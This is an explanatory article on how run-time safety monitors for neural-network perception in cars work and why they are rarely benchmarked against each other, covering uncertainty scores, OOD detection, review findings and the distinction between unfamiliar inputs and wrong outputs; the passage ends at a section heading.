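# How safety mechanisms for AI in cars are compared and benchmarked

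## What are these safety mechanisms, and what assessment is missing?

Modern cars use neural networks to turn camera, radar and lidar signals into a description of the road: where the lanes are, which objects are nearby and what kind of objects they are. Automated emergency braking, lane keeping and hands-off motorway driving all rely on that description. A neural network learns from labelled examples rather than hand-written rules, and it produces an output even for inputs that look nothing like those examples. Engineers therefore add safety mechanisms inside or beside the network to detect when an output is probably wrong and start a safer behaviour in time. Researchers have proposed many such mechanisms. To choose among them, a carmaker needs to know how many errors each one catches, how often it intervenes unnecessarily and how much computing power it uses.

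### From the camera to the fallback

In an invented example, a car approaches a person standing at the kerb, half hidden behind a parcel trolley. The camera network has three classes, and it assigns 0.976 to "static object", 0.018 to "pedestrian" and the rest to "vehicle". The planning software, which sets speed and path, receives the label "static object" and holds the car's speed, because static objects do not move into the road. The camera, chip and code all work as designed, and the hazard comes from the limits of what the network learned. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) explains that ISO 26262 covers failures caused by faults, while ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers hazards from performance limits and foreseeable misuse.

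The high score makes the error worse. Pitale, Abbaspour and Upadhyay (2024), in *Inherent Diverse Redundant Safety Mechanisms for AI-based Software Elements in Automotive Applications*, call a model overconfident when it predicts with high certainty although the situation is very uncertain, and they argue that such a model fails silently, since the software downstream gets no warning. They borrow a formula from control theory to show how the error travels. If the driving action A is a function F of the perceived state X, an error ΔX in that state changes the action by roughly

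ΔA ≈ Σᵢ (∂F/∂Xᵢ) · ΔXᵢ

so that errors in many state variables add up. The formula suits small errors, such as a distance that is off by half a metre. It suits the pedestrian less well, because a wrong class is a jump from one kind of behaviour to another.

A monitor is a safety mechanism that runs beside the network and accepts or rejects its outputs. It uses the camera image, the network's internal values or its final scores to compute one number for how doubtful an output is. If that number is below a threshold, the output goes to the planner. Otherwise the car falls back, for example by slowing down, relying on radar or lidar instead, or asking the driver to take over.

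Abbaspour and colleagues describe how such a fallback rule could work for a related task, checking that the car is still inside its operational design domain (ODD), the set of roads, weather and speeds for which its engineers designed the function. The module computes a confidence score at least five times a second. If the score drops below 0.80, the system must request a safe state within 100 milliseconds, which means an alert to the driver and a controlled deceleration. They offer these figures as a proof of concept and do not test them. In the worst case, the score drops just after one computation, the next comes 200 milliseconds later, and the request takes another 100. At 100 km/h, the car travels about eight metres in that time.

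Real crashes are harder to interpret than invented ones. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Pitale and colleagues interpret the crash as a case of overconfidence in the perception model. They cite the accident investigation but report no confidence scores from the vehicle, so their interpretation is unconfirmed. It also doesn't establish whether any particular monitor would have rejected the model's output.

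### Mechanisms, measures and the moment at which they act

The terms "safety mechanism" and "safety measure" come from ISO 26262, the standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. The 2018 edition, quoted by Pitale and colleagues, defines a safety mechanism as a technical solution that detects, mitigates or tolerates faults, or controls or avoids failures, so that the system keeps its intended function or reaches a safe state. "Safety measure" is a broader term that covers both technical solutions and activities such as design reviews.

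Pitale and colleagues add their own distinction between run-time and design-time measures. A run-time measure is present, or has perceivable effects, while the system is in use, whereas a design-time measure is a step in the development process, such as verification. Fraunhofer IKS (2025), a German research institute for safe intelligent systems, distinguishes development-time from operational-time measures in nearly the same way. Its example of an operational-time measure is the detection of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data. Some methods fit both categories, since engineers tune a parameter during development and the car then uses it while driving.

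Distribution-shift detectors show why the distinction matters. They compare the distribution P of the training data with the distribution Q of the data the network receives in use, for instance through the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σₓ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)), which is zero when the two are identical and grows as they become more different. Engineers can take a large divergence as a sign that a fleet has moved into conditions the training data did not cover, and that the network may need retraining. But because estimating Q takes many samples, the detector cannot reject a single frame, such as the one with the parcel trolley.

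Software engineers used run-time checks long before neural networks. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) reproduces the list of error-detection mechanisms in the edition of ISO 26262 then in force: range checks, plausibility checks, detection of data errors, an external monitoring facility, control flow monitoring and diverse software design. A range check would miss the pedestrian error, because 0.976 is a valid number between 0 and 1. The monitors in this field come closest to the plausibility check and the external monitoring facility. Their developers sometimes explicitly present them as safety mechanisms of the kind the standard describes. For example, *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) presents its run-time monitor, FAME, as a verifiable safety mechanism under ISO 26262.

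### How each family produces its score

The cheapest score is already there. A classifier ends in one raw value zᵢ per class, its logit, and the softmax function turns these values into positive numbers that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Logits of 6, 2 and 1 give the scores in the pedestrian example. The simplest monitor rejects an output when the largest pᵢ does not exceed a threshold. *Machine Learning Methods for Enhanced Reliable Perception of Autonomous Systems* (Henne, Gansloser and colleagues) reports that familiar inputs tend to get larger softmax scores than unfamiliar ones, which is why researchers use this rule as a baseline. It also reports that the scores are often too high. One reason is that the formula makes the scores add up to one over the classes the network knows, and none of those classes stands for "something else".

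Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant T before the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

With T = 2, the score for "static object" falls from 0.976 to 0.82, and the score for "pedestrian" rises to 0.11. The order of the classes stays the same, so the network's confidence changes but its predicted class does not. Engineers choose T to improve calibration, the agreement between confidence and the share of outputs that are correct. For example, about 80% of all outputs with a score of 0.8 should be right. For OOD detection, they choose T to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs as widely as possible, sometimes after slightly perturbing the image to raise the scores of familiar inputs. Henne and colleagues point out that the calibration holds relative to the training data and breaks down for inputs that differ too much from them.

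Other methods leave the final scores aside and examine the activations, the values that the network computes in its hidden layers. The Mahalanobis distance method records where the activations f(x) of each class usually lie, as a mean μ_c for class c and a shared covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely and in which directions they scatter. A new input gets its distance to the nearest class:

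d²(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

In one dimension, this is the number of standard deviations from the mean. If an activation is usually around 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 is three standard deviations away, and a monitor could flag it as suspicious. The method doesn't require changing the network's architecture, and Pitale and colleagues say it works well when some training labels are wrong or there are few samples.

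An isolation forest looks for outliers by cutting the data up at random. Each tree picks a feature and a split value by chance, then repeats this on both halves until the points stand alone. An unusual point needs few cuts. With h(x) for the number of cuts, E[h(x)] for its average over all trees and c(n) for the average one would expect among n samples, the score is

s(x) = 2^(−E[h(x)]/c(n)), with c(n) = 2H(n−1) − 2(n−1)/n

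where H(i) is roughly ln(i) + 0.577. For 256 samples c(n) comes to about 10.2. A point that takes four cuts on average scores 0.76, and one that takes twelve scores 0.44; the higher score marks the likelier outlier.

The local outlier factor instead compares the density of data around a point with the density around its neighbours. It estimates each density from the distances to the k nearest neighbours, then divides the neighbours' average density by the point's own. A value near 1 means the densities are similar, and a value well above 1 means the point is more isolated than its neighbours. Because the comparison is local, this method can find a point that is unusual for its neighbourhood but not for the data as a whole, which the isolation forest tends to miss. Pitale and colleagues describe a monitor by Luan and others that applies both techniques to hidden activations, with one detector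 per layer. The monitor flags an input as unfamiliar as soon as any detector does. It starts at the output end of the network, where layers have fewer neurons and checking them requires less computation.

All these scores depend on the features a classifier learned to tell its own classes apart. *Position*, a critique of such detectors, argues that these features are the wrong basis for detecting unfamiliar objects. Training a network to separate cats from dogs does not require it to learn what distinguishes an aeroplane from both, so it may confidently label an aeroplane "cat". The argument is one of principle and does not include an estimate of how often this happens on the road, but it gives a reason to expect that some unfamiliar objects will produce ordinary activations in the hidden layers too.

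Another group of methods is based on why an output is uncertain. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the observation, such as a grainy sensor image or motion blur that smears a pedestrian at dusk. Henne and colleagues stress that more training data cannot reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model fits the data, and it shrinks as data accumulate. A pedestrian in a carnival costume can cause it even in a sharp, well-lit image if the training set contained no costumes.

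A single softmax score mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, but comparing the scores of several different networks can separate them. If ten networks each give the object a score of 0.5 for "pedestrian" and 0.5 for "static object", they all indicate that the image is ambiguous, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. If five networks instead give "pedestrian" a score near 1 and the other five give "static object" a score near 1, the average for each class is still about 0.5, but the disagreement between the networks is a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

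Deep ensembles produce this signal directly. Engineers train several networks independently from different random starting points on the same data, average their outputs and use the spread as the score. Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen neurons; if it stays on in use, each pass of the same image runs through a slightly different network θₜ, and the prediction becomes an average over N passes:

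p(y|x) ≈ (1/N) Σₜ p(y|x, θₜ)

Pitale and colleagues say a dependable estimate takes tens or hundreds of passes, which is a serious burden for a car that has to process many frames a second. Bayesian neural networks replace each weight with a probability distribution, which doubles the number of parameters in the common Gaussian form. None of these methods helps when all the sampled networks share the same mistake. If they all learned from data in which half-hidden upright shapes were bollards, they will agree on "static object", and the spread of their predictions will be small.

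In the remaining families, the model learns during training to flag doubtful inputs. A reject class is an extra output for "none of the above". With two ordinary classes, the probabilities satisfy P(positive) + P(negative) + P(reject) = 1. The monitor needs hardly any further computation, because it rejects an input whenever the reject class has the highest probability. The difficulty is in the training data, which must contain or imply examples of what to reject. Mohseni and others, whose method Pitale and colleagues describe, use several reject classes and train in two steps, first on labelled images and then on a mixture of labelled and unlabelled ones.

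Learned confidence adds an output to the network, or to a second network, that predicts whether the classification is right. This output is trained on the classifier's own correct and incorrect answers. Henne and colleagues describe a related method, selective prediction, in which the model may decline to answer for a fixed penalty during training. More elaborate versions train a separate rejection function. The size of the penalty determines when the model should decline. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.1 for declining, then declining has the lower expected penalty whenever the chance of error exceeds 10%. They add that this guards against inputs the network would get wrong, which is a different aim from finding unfamiliar inputs.

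Evidential networks output an amount of evidence eₖ ≥ 0 for each of K classes instead of a finished probability. These amounts set the shape of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible class probabilities, and the uncertainty follows from the total:

u = K / (K + Σₖ eₖ)

With three classes, u is 1 when there is no evidence and 0.1 when there are 27 units of evidence. The network can therefore distinguish, in one pass, an image with much evidence for two rival classes from an image with no evidence for any class. Prior networks, a related design, learn to output a flat distribution for unfamiliar inputs, so they need examples of such inputs, or synthetic substitutes, during training.

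### Four outcomes of a monitored prediction

These scores have no common unit, so most pairs of them cannot be compared directly. For example, a Mahalanobis distance of 9 cannot be compared with an evidential uncertainty of 0.4. Once each monitor has a threshold, however, it either accepts or rejects each output of the network, and that output is either right or wrong. The table shows the four combinations, with invented counts for 1,000 outputs, 50 of which are wrong.

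| | Monitor accepts | Monitor rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Output is right | Useful output: the function carries on (890) | False alarm: the car falls back without need (60) |
| Output is wrong | Missed error: the car acts on a wrong output (10) | Caught error: the car falls back with reason (40) |

The monitor reduces the number of wrong outputs the car would act on from 50 to 10. It also interrupts the function 60 times when the output is correct, which lowers availability, the share of inputs for which the function keeps working. A single summary figure would hide this trade-off. The monitor makes the right decision in 930 of the 1,000 cases, whereas a monitor that accepts every output would do so in 950 without catching any errors.

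A stricter threshold turns some missed errors into caught ones and some useful outputs into false alarms. At the extreme, the monitor rejects every output, so it misses no errors but the function it monitors is never available. In Abbaspour and colleagues' ODD example, engineers raise the required confidence from 0.80 to, say, 0.85 if tests show a risk above the acceptable level. They need the four counts at both settings to know whether the change is enough and how many more interruptions it causes. Catching an error also helps only if the fallback is safe and quick enough, and a false alarm that leads to hard braking on a motorway can create a new hazard.

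### The assessment that is missing

Pitale and colleagues at NVIDIA, Qualcomm and Saab reviewed most of these families for automotive safety. In their abstract, they note a lack of systematic assessment, especially for safety-critical automotive use. They also observe that many of the methods adapt poorly to the fast response that a car requires. They give little evidence that assessment is lacking, since they don't count which methods researchers have tested and on what. Some assessment already existed in 2024, as a group at Fraunhofer had benchmarked several uncertainty methods with safety-related measures in 2020.

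Their own contribution to closing the gap is a table of nine mechanisms with the advantages and drawbacks of each, and a verdict on whether it can serve as a run-time measure. In condensed form:

| Mechanism | Main advantages listed | Main drawbacks listed | Run-time measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject class | Little post-processing; works well near the edge of the training data | Needs assumptions about outliers and altered training | Yes |
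| Isolation forest | Fast; handles many dimensions; needs no OOD data | False positives; weak on local outliers; computing overhead | Yes |
| Local outlier factor | Finds global and local outliers | Computing overhead; score hard to interpret | Yes |
| Softmax score | No extra computing time | Overconfidence, hence false negatives | No |
| Temperature scaling | No extra computing time; no change to training | Sensitive to T; overconfidence remains possible | No |
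| Mahalanobis distance | Detects outliers in multivariate data | Needs a matrix inverse; likely computing and memory overhead | No |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Output reflects uncertainty | Large computing power and memory | Maybe |
| Bayesian network | Output reflects uncertainty | Large computing power and memory; longer training | Maybe |
| Deep ensemble | Output reflects uncertainty; diversity | Large computing power and memory | Maybe |

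The table contains no measurements, such as error rates, delays or memory use, and names no dataset or network on which anyone ran all nine mechanisms under the same conditions. Pitale and colleagues list speed and efficiency among the isolation forest's advantages and computing overhead among its drawbacks. Both can be true, depending on the comparison, but an engineer with a fixed number of milliseconds to process each frame cannot tell from this whether the method is fast enough.

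The run-time verdicts also need careful reading. The review defines a run-time measure as one that is present or has perceivable effects in use, and a threshold on the softmax score easily meets that definition. Pitale and colleagues seem to have answered "no" because they want mechanisms that can feed a voter (a component that combines several detectors) and exclude methods that offer no separate diagnostic output. In their table, the answers on run-time use and on voting coincide in all nine rows. The verdicts are best read as judgements of fit with one proposed architecture, and they are little evidence of whether a softmax threshold or a Mahalanobis distance would catch the pedestrian error. Pitale also co-authored the reject-class method of Mohseni and others, which belongs to one of the three families with a "yes".

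Two of the printed formulas contain errors, so the original papers are a better source for implementing the methods. The Mahalanobis distance formula omits the mean, and the isolation forest formula omits the minus sign in the exponent, which would give the most ordinary points the highest scores. The table does not include learned confidence or evidential networks.

An engineer would instead need the four-outcome table filled in for each mechanism, using the same network, the same driving data, and the same rule for choosing thresholds, along with each mechanism's computing time. Pitale and colleagues left such work for later. They announced experiments on how the redundant mechanisms affect performance, a closer study of whether the mechanisms differ in the errors they make, and an extension from classifiers to regression models, which output quantities such as distances.

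Pitale and colleagues published the review as an SAE technical paper in April 2024, and searches by author and topic up to October 2026 found no experimental follow-up. Abbaspour has continued to publish on the safety of automotive AI with other colleagues at Qualcomm. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) addresses the data that networks learn from, and lists among its contributions a framework for dataset requirements and a worked case study, but no experiments on monitors. The 2026 paper with the 0.80 threshold cites the review in its introduction to support the point that AI algorithms can behave unpredictably, but tests none of the nine mechanisms. More overviews have also appeared, including *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*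 (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025).

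## Why are the methods so seldom compared head to head?

Reviewing monitors is easier than testing them. A reviewer can work from published papers, whereas an experimenter has to obtain or rebuild every monitor, attach them all to the same network, and run them on the same images with the same freedom to tune. Few researchers have done this, partly because of how the field divides its work and partly because of how the monitors are built.

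### What the reviews found about evaluation

A published comparison may contain no new tests. In *A Comparison of Uncertainty Estimation Approaches in Deep Learning Components*, Arnez, Espinoza and colleagues (2020) covered twelve variants of uncertainty estimation for autonomous vehicles without rerunning any of them. They picked representative papers and condensed the published results into verbal ratings, such as "good", "fair" or "bad" for calibration.

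The ratings come from seven tasks, ranging from traffic sign recognition to predicting a steering angle. Deep ensembles get the only "good" for calibration, and some direct tests support that rating. In the cited studies, ensembles did better than Monte Carlo dropout on segmentation and depth estimation. Dropout came close to them in the 2020 Fraunhofer benchmark on traffic signs. The "bad" for networks that output the parameters of a probability distribution comes from object detection with lidar, a task for which the table lists no ensemble. An engineer therefore can't read "good" and "bad" as two points on one scale. Three of the twelve calibration ratings are "undefined", and two entries for memory use read "slow", which describes speed rather than memory.

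*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 studies on monitoring machine learning in any field, selected from 9,147 results in six databases. Of these, 100 came from the formal literature and 36 from preprints, company blogs, tool documentation and similar sources. In total, 72 studies tested their ideas in laboratory experiments, simulations or small case studies, 32 had no evaluation beyond a small example, and only 18 reported an industrial evaluation or a study with practitioners. The remaining 14 were conceptual papers, experience reports and one opinion piece.

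Forty of the 136 studies list improved accuracy among their benefits, but Naveed and colleagues name only two whose goal was to evaluate monitoring methods. That count is probably too low, because their pool also includes a 2021 benchmark of safety monitors by Ferreira and others, which they file under a different goal. Still, far more studies claim an improvement than set out to check such claims. Eighty of the studies state limitations, which for 21 of them include an evaluation that was too simple, too small or too far from industrial practice.

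These figures describe monitoring in general, including servers and business software, so the shares for road perception could differ. The review also leaves out papers that present only a new detector for OOD inputs or data drift, on the grounds that they cover too little of the wider monitoring process. This excludes much of the literature on the Mahalanobis distance and similar scores.

### Many names for one task

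The exclusion reflects how separately the research communities work. Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman, in *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, call the detection of perception errors "introspection" and note that others study run-time safety under keywords such as open-set recognition, anomaly detection, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection and corner case detection. Safety engineers use other terms, and *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* lists safety kernels, safety managers, safety bags and emergency layers. A researcher who searches for one of these terms can easily miss a competing method published under another.

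Reviewers also differ in which systems they cover. Yatbaz and colleagues leave out end-to-end systems, which turn camera images directly into driving commands, whereas Arnez and colleagues include several studies of steering angle prediction. Some of the names reflect real differences, such as that between drift detectors and monitors of single images. But a softmax threshold is the same software whether its developer calls it an anomaly detector or a safety monitor, and only habit keeps researchers from testing it against competing methods.

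### Different tasks, errors and datasets

Differences between perception tasks are harder to overcome. The review by Yatbaz and colleagues sorts monitors by the function they watch. Its tables list 28 studies for classification, 21 for object detection and 15 for semantic segmentation, in which the network assigns a class to every pixel. Only two of the 61 distinct studies appear under more than one task. The true overlap is slightly larger, because the review's text describes a few other methods that researchers tried on two tasks, including one by Ranjbar and others for image classification and road-scene segmentation.

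What counts as an error depends on the task. A classifier's label is either right or wrong. An object detector also draws a box, which researchers judge by intersection over union (IoU), the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If a predicted box has the right size but sits a quarter of its width too far to the left, its IoU is 0.75/1.25 = 0.6. If researchers require an IoU of 0.5, this detection is correct and a monitor that rejects it raises a false alarm, but if they require 0.7, the same rejection catches an error. A predicted steering angle is always off by some amount, so researchers have to choose a tolerance before they can count errors.

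Even monitors for the same task may detect different kinds of failure. Some monitors for object detectors flag frames in which the detector's average precision drops, while others flag individual objects that the detector missed. A catch rate of 90% could therefore mean 90% of low-precision frames in one paper and 90% of missed pedestrians in another.

The choice of test images adds more variation. According to *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, researchers commonly build a test for unfamiliar objects by joining two datasets with different classes, treating one as familiar and the other as unfamiliar. Others split the classes of a single dataset. To imitate bad weather or sensor faults, they add artificial noise to ordinary photographs or change the conditions in a driving simulator. Ten datasets allow 90 combinations of a familiar and an unfamiliar set, even before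 any choice of noise, so two papers can easily have none in common. Researchers also disagree on which images should be rejected. Some count every unfamiliar image, and others count only images that the network gets wrong.

### Monitors built for one network

Many monitors depend on the internals of the network they check. In a method by Cheng and others, described by Yatbaz and colleagues, engineers record which neurons are active for each training image and store the patterns as binary codes, sorted by class. In use, the monitor compares the code for a new image with the stored codes for the predicted class and accepts the output if few enough positions differ. Because the codes refer to particular neurons, engineers have to record them again if a carmaker replaces the network, and the new codes may not separate right from wrong outputs equally well.

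Monitors that examine only the input image avoid this dependence, and engineers can move them from one network to another unchanged. Their results may still not carry over, because the new network can fail on different images. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* points out that two networks trained on the same dataset don't necessarily learn the same features.

Some mechanisms also change the network itself, so comparing the monitors alone can favour the combination of network and monitor that misses more errors. The hardness predictor HP-Net, for example, is trained in alternation with the classifier so that each improves the other. In a hypothetical case, an ordinary classifier makes 50 errors on 1,000 images, and its external monitor catches 80% of them. A jointly trained classifier makes 30 errors, and its built-in monitor catches 70%. The external monitor has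 the higher catch rate, but it misses 10 errors and the built-in one misses 9.

Some safety mechanisms can be compared only by retraining the network for each one. This takes time and computing power, and the networks may not all be trained equally well.

### Unequal tuning

Monitors also differ in whether their developers use real OOD examples. ODIN, which combines temperature scaling with slightly perturbed images, has two settings that were originally chosen using OOD examples. Hsu and others later adapted it to work without them. Mohseni and others include unfamiliar images in the training data for their reject-class method. Nitsch and others instead train a generative network to create artificial outliers, so they don't need real ones.

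A monitor tuned on foggy images has an obvious advantage in a fog test over one whose developers never had such images. Both results are valid, but the first shows how well a monitor can perform when engineers know which conditions to expect, and the second shows what happens when they don't. A carmaker needs both kinds of result, because its engineers can collect examples of fog but not of every object that might fall off a lorry.

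Hidden settings can give a developer an advantage even without outlier examples. Developers of methods that use hidden activations must choose a layer and a way to summarise its values. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* reports that the best layer and method vary by dataset and that researchers have not agreed on how to choose them.

Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good combinations of settings, and chance shifts each measured score independently, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. The combination with the best score will then look about 1.9 points better than it is. If the developer runs a competing method only once, with its default settings, that method's score is not inflated in this way. Choosing the settings on separate images removes the bias, provided the developer does not look at the test images first. It is unknown how often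 published results contain this bias, but it would make new methods look better in the papers that introduce them than in other papers.

### Private data and unwritten requirements

Companies commonly store many frames from systems in use so they can label them later and retrain their networks. These recordings come closest to the conditions in which a monitor has to work. Yatbaz and colleagues find that published studies mostly rely on public datasets or simulators instead to obtain cases in which perception fails, and that even these studies may be hard to reproduce.

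Naveed and colleagues say that privacy and organisational restrictions are among the reasons practitioners can't share real datasets, and suggest that a lack of real-world case studies may explain why there are few industrial evaluations. They write about machine learning in general, so the evidence that secrecy prevents comparisons in driving is indirect. Secrecy is still a plausible reason, especially for monitors that need access to hidden layers, because an outside researcher would need the carmaker's network as well as its images.

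A more basic obstacle is that nobody has settled what a monitor must achieve. For simple machines, engineers can derive the requirement from the hazard. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* gives the example of a mobile robot that must not hit a person. Engineers turn this into a rule the monitor can check by comparing the robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle its laser senses. Every monitor for that robot must meet the same rule, so a test can show which ones do.

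The translation fails for an emergency braking system that has to stop for pedestrians but only slow down slightly for a moving vehicle. A simple laser signal can't distinguish the two, and a rule to stop for every object would make the function nearly useless. A rule about the raw pixel values of a camera image can't express what counts as a collision. The requirement therefore has to refer to the neural network's output and specify which errors matter. Dreossi and others showed that an obstacle detector's errors are dangerous only at certain speeds and distances. In most test sets, missing a pedestrian 15 metres ahead counts the same as missing one 150 metres ahead, although only the nearer pedestrian requires immediate braking.

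Without an agreed requirement, researchers choose the metric that suits their own purpose. The same survey lists eleven metrics for detection alone, and Yatbaz and colleagues find that the field still lacks metrics centred on safety. They also find few studies that report how much computing a monitor needs, and no baseline for it. Naveed and colleagues describe a similar problem outside driving, where practitioners typically decide what to monitor from past incidents, intuition or trial and error.

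### Do the rankings hold when the test changes?

These differences matter more because no monitor appears to be clearly better than the rest. A clearly better one would come out ahead in most tests anyway. Ferreira and others retested several monitors for image classifiers in 2021, and *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* reports unsatisfactory results for methods that had done well in their original papers. Three people worked on both this survey and the retest, so the survey's judgement is not independent. Part of the decline may also come from a change in what was measured. OOD detectors are meant to recognise unfamiliar images, but the retest judged them by whether they caught the network's mistakes, and on that measure they missed many errors and raised many false alarms.

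In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared three well-known methods on the same task while varying the data. The methods were the largest softmax score, ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance, and each had a claim to be the best on datasets its developers had selected. On a standardised set of 16 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets, none was inherently better than the others. Using small artificial datasets, the researchers explain that the best method depends on how the familiar and unfamiliar data are arranged.

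An invented example shows how this can happen. A network describes each input by two features, and the training data form two clouds, one per class, with centres at (−3, 0) and (3, 0). Both have a standard deviation of 2 along the first feature and 1 along the second. For an input with first feature x, the ideal score of the right-hand class is 1/(1 + exp(−1.5x)), and the second feature plays no part. Two unfamiliar inputs then get these values:

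| Unfamiliar input | Largest softmax score | Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), midway between the clouds | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| (3, 8), far above the right-hand cloud | 0.99 | 8 |

The softmax monitor catches the input at the midpoint, because its score of 0.50 is the lowest possible with two classes, but it accepts the distant input with near certainty. The Mahalanobis monitor easily catches the distant input but accepts the one at the midpoint. That input is 1.5 from the nearest centre, and about a third of the training inputs in each class lie farther than that from their own centre. The softmax monitor would therefore look better on a test set full of ambiguous mixtures, and the Mahalanobis monitor on one full of strange objects.

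Averaging over many datasets does not solve the problem, because the result depends on which datasets are chosen. If monitor A scores 95, 95 and 70 on three datasets and monitor B scores 85 on each, A has the higher average, 86.7 to 85. Adding a fourth dataset with the same scores as the third lowers A's average to 82.5, which puts B ahead.

Tajwar and colleagues found that a shortage of training data can also reverse the order of two methods on the same pair of datasets. The Mahalanobis distance is particularly vulnerable because it requires estimating a covariance matrix. With 512 features, the matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, which a few hundred images can't determine reliably. Tajwar and colleagues propose a method that learns to compare inputs in pairs and needs no such matrix. They report that it improves on the Mahalanobis distance when data are scarce, though this is again a claim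 by a method's own developers.

More broadly, they suggest that OOD detection may be too wide a problem for any one method, and that researchers should study more specific kinds of unfamiliar data. For a car, this could mean separate results for unknown objects, bad weather and sensor faults. An engineer could then weight each result by how often that condition occurs in the ODD, instead of relying on an average with someone else's weights.

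Other researchers have responded with a larger common test for OOD detection in image classification. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) reports results for nearly 40 methods and their combinations on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The earlier version used small datasets. The new version also adds a "full-spectrum" setting, which tests OOD detection together with the network's ability to cope with changed conditions. In this setting, a monitor should accept a photograph of a familiar object in unfamiliar snow, and it loses points if it rejects it because of the snow. This is closer to what a car needs than the standard setting, in which familiar images all resemble the training data. But the platform tests whole-image classification of general photographs, so it can't show how the same methods would rank on an object detector in traffic.

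### What a common benchmark would and would not fix

A benchmark of the same kind for driving would remove the differences in datasets, error definitions and metrics within each task. The separate vocabularies would also no longer prevent comparison, because an "anomaly detector" and an "introspection" method would have to process the same images. The organisers could partly address unequal tuning by keeping the test images secret, giving every participant the same number of attempts, and publishing separate rankings for monitors that use outlier examples and monitors that don't.

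Benchmark results would still depend on the networks used. A benchmark with three networks supports conclusions about only those three, so a carmaker would still have to repeat the test on its own network, but it would have a shorter list of candidates and a tested procedure. Rankings would also remain unstable, but readers could see this if the organisers published the result for each dataset alongside the average.

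A public benchmark can't include recordings that companies refuse to release. Naveed and colleagues propose synthetic data that resemble the originals instead, or at least descriptions of what went wrong in use and how engineers resolved it. The best-ranked monitor may also still miss too many pedestrians, and a ranking doesn't determine how many misses are acceptable. Someone has to decide that before the result can count as evidence of safety.

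*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* calls for common benchmarks, as do Yatbaz and colleagues. Yatbaz and colleagues say this work has begun in semantic segmentation, with shared tests for pixel-wise uncertainty, unknown objects and OOD detection, and ask for a similar effort for the other perception functions.

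## Should a mechanism be judged on unfamiliar inputs or on wrong outputs?

Comparing monitors on a common benchmark requires specifying which images they should reject. For example, a camera network trained without images of snow might still correctly recognise a cyclist in a snowstorm. A benchmark for unfamiliar inputs would count a monitor's rejection of that image as correct, while a benchmark for wrong outputs would count it as a false alarm.

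### Three boundaries

Researchers and safety engineers use three boundaries. In the table, x is an input, f(x) is the network's output and Ω(x) is the correct answer.

| Kind of input | Condition | The boundary depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the ODD | x ∉ C, where C holds all inputs that the specified operating conditions can produce | The engineers' specification |
| Out-of-distribution (OOD) | x ∉ D_ID, where D_ID holds all inputs from the same distribution as the training data | The training data |
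| Out-of-model-scope | x ∉ D_f, where D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)} | The particular network |

The term "out-of-model-scope" comes from *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022). If a carmaker trains a new network on the same images, the operational design domain (ODD) and the training distribution stay the same, but the model's scope changes because the new network makes different mistakes.

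Hodge and colleagues draw similar boundaries as nested regions. The outermost region, W, contains everything a vehicle could encounter. The ODD, C, lies inside W, and M, the part of the ODD that the model covers, lies inside C. M has holes, labelled B, where the model fails because of its structure or training.

Their example is a traffic sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside C because nobody designed the car for Chinese roads. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images belongs to C but may lie outside M. A sign that the network failed to learn because of the chosen training settings falls into B. The detector may get all three signs wrong, but engineers can keep the car out of China in the first case, collect more images in the second, and retrain the network in the third. A monitor that flags the Chinese sign as unfamiliar may still accept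 the wrong label for the sign the network failed to learn.

For a fully autonomous car with no limits on where it may drive, C equals W, and the Chinese sign moves inside the ODD.

Real training data can include images from outside the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a system is meant to operate. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) checked a dataset for detecting runways from a landing aircraft against the specified approach path. Only 7,868 of its 12,212 training images, about 64%, were inside the ODD. Some conditions outside the ODD would therefore be familiar to a network trained on the full set.

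The vocabulary also varies. Guérin and colleagues use "OOD" and "out-of-model-scope" for two ways of scoring a monitor, and the same monitor can be scored both ways. Dario and colleagues, who include Guérin, also sort monitors by the signal they use. They call a monitor OOD only if it examines the input or other sensor data and ignores the network. By that rule, the Mahalanobis distance is an out-of-model-scope monitor, although most papers present it as an OOD detector. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses nearly the same term for inputs that fail to activate the internal features the output should depend on. Under that definition, an input can be out of scope even if the network's output happens to be correct.

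### Unfamiliarity as a proxy for error

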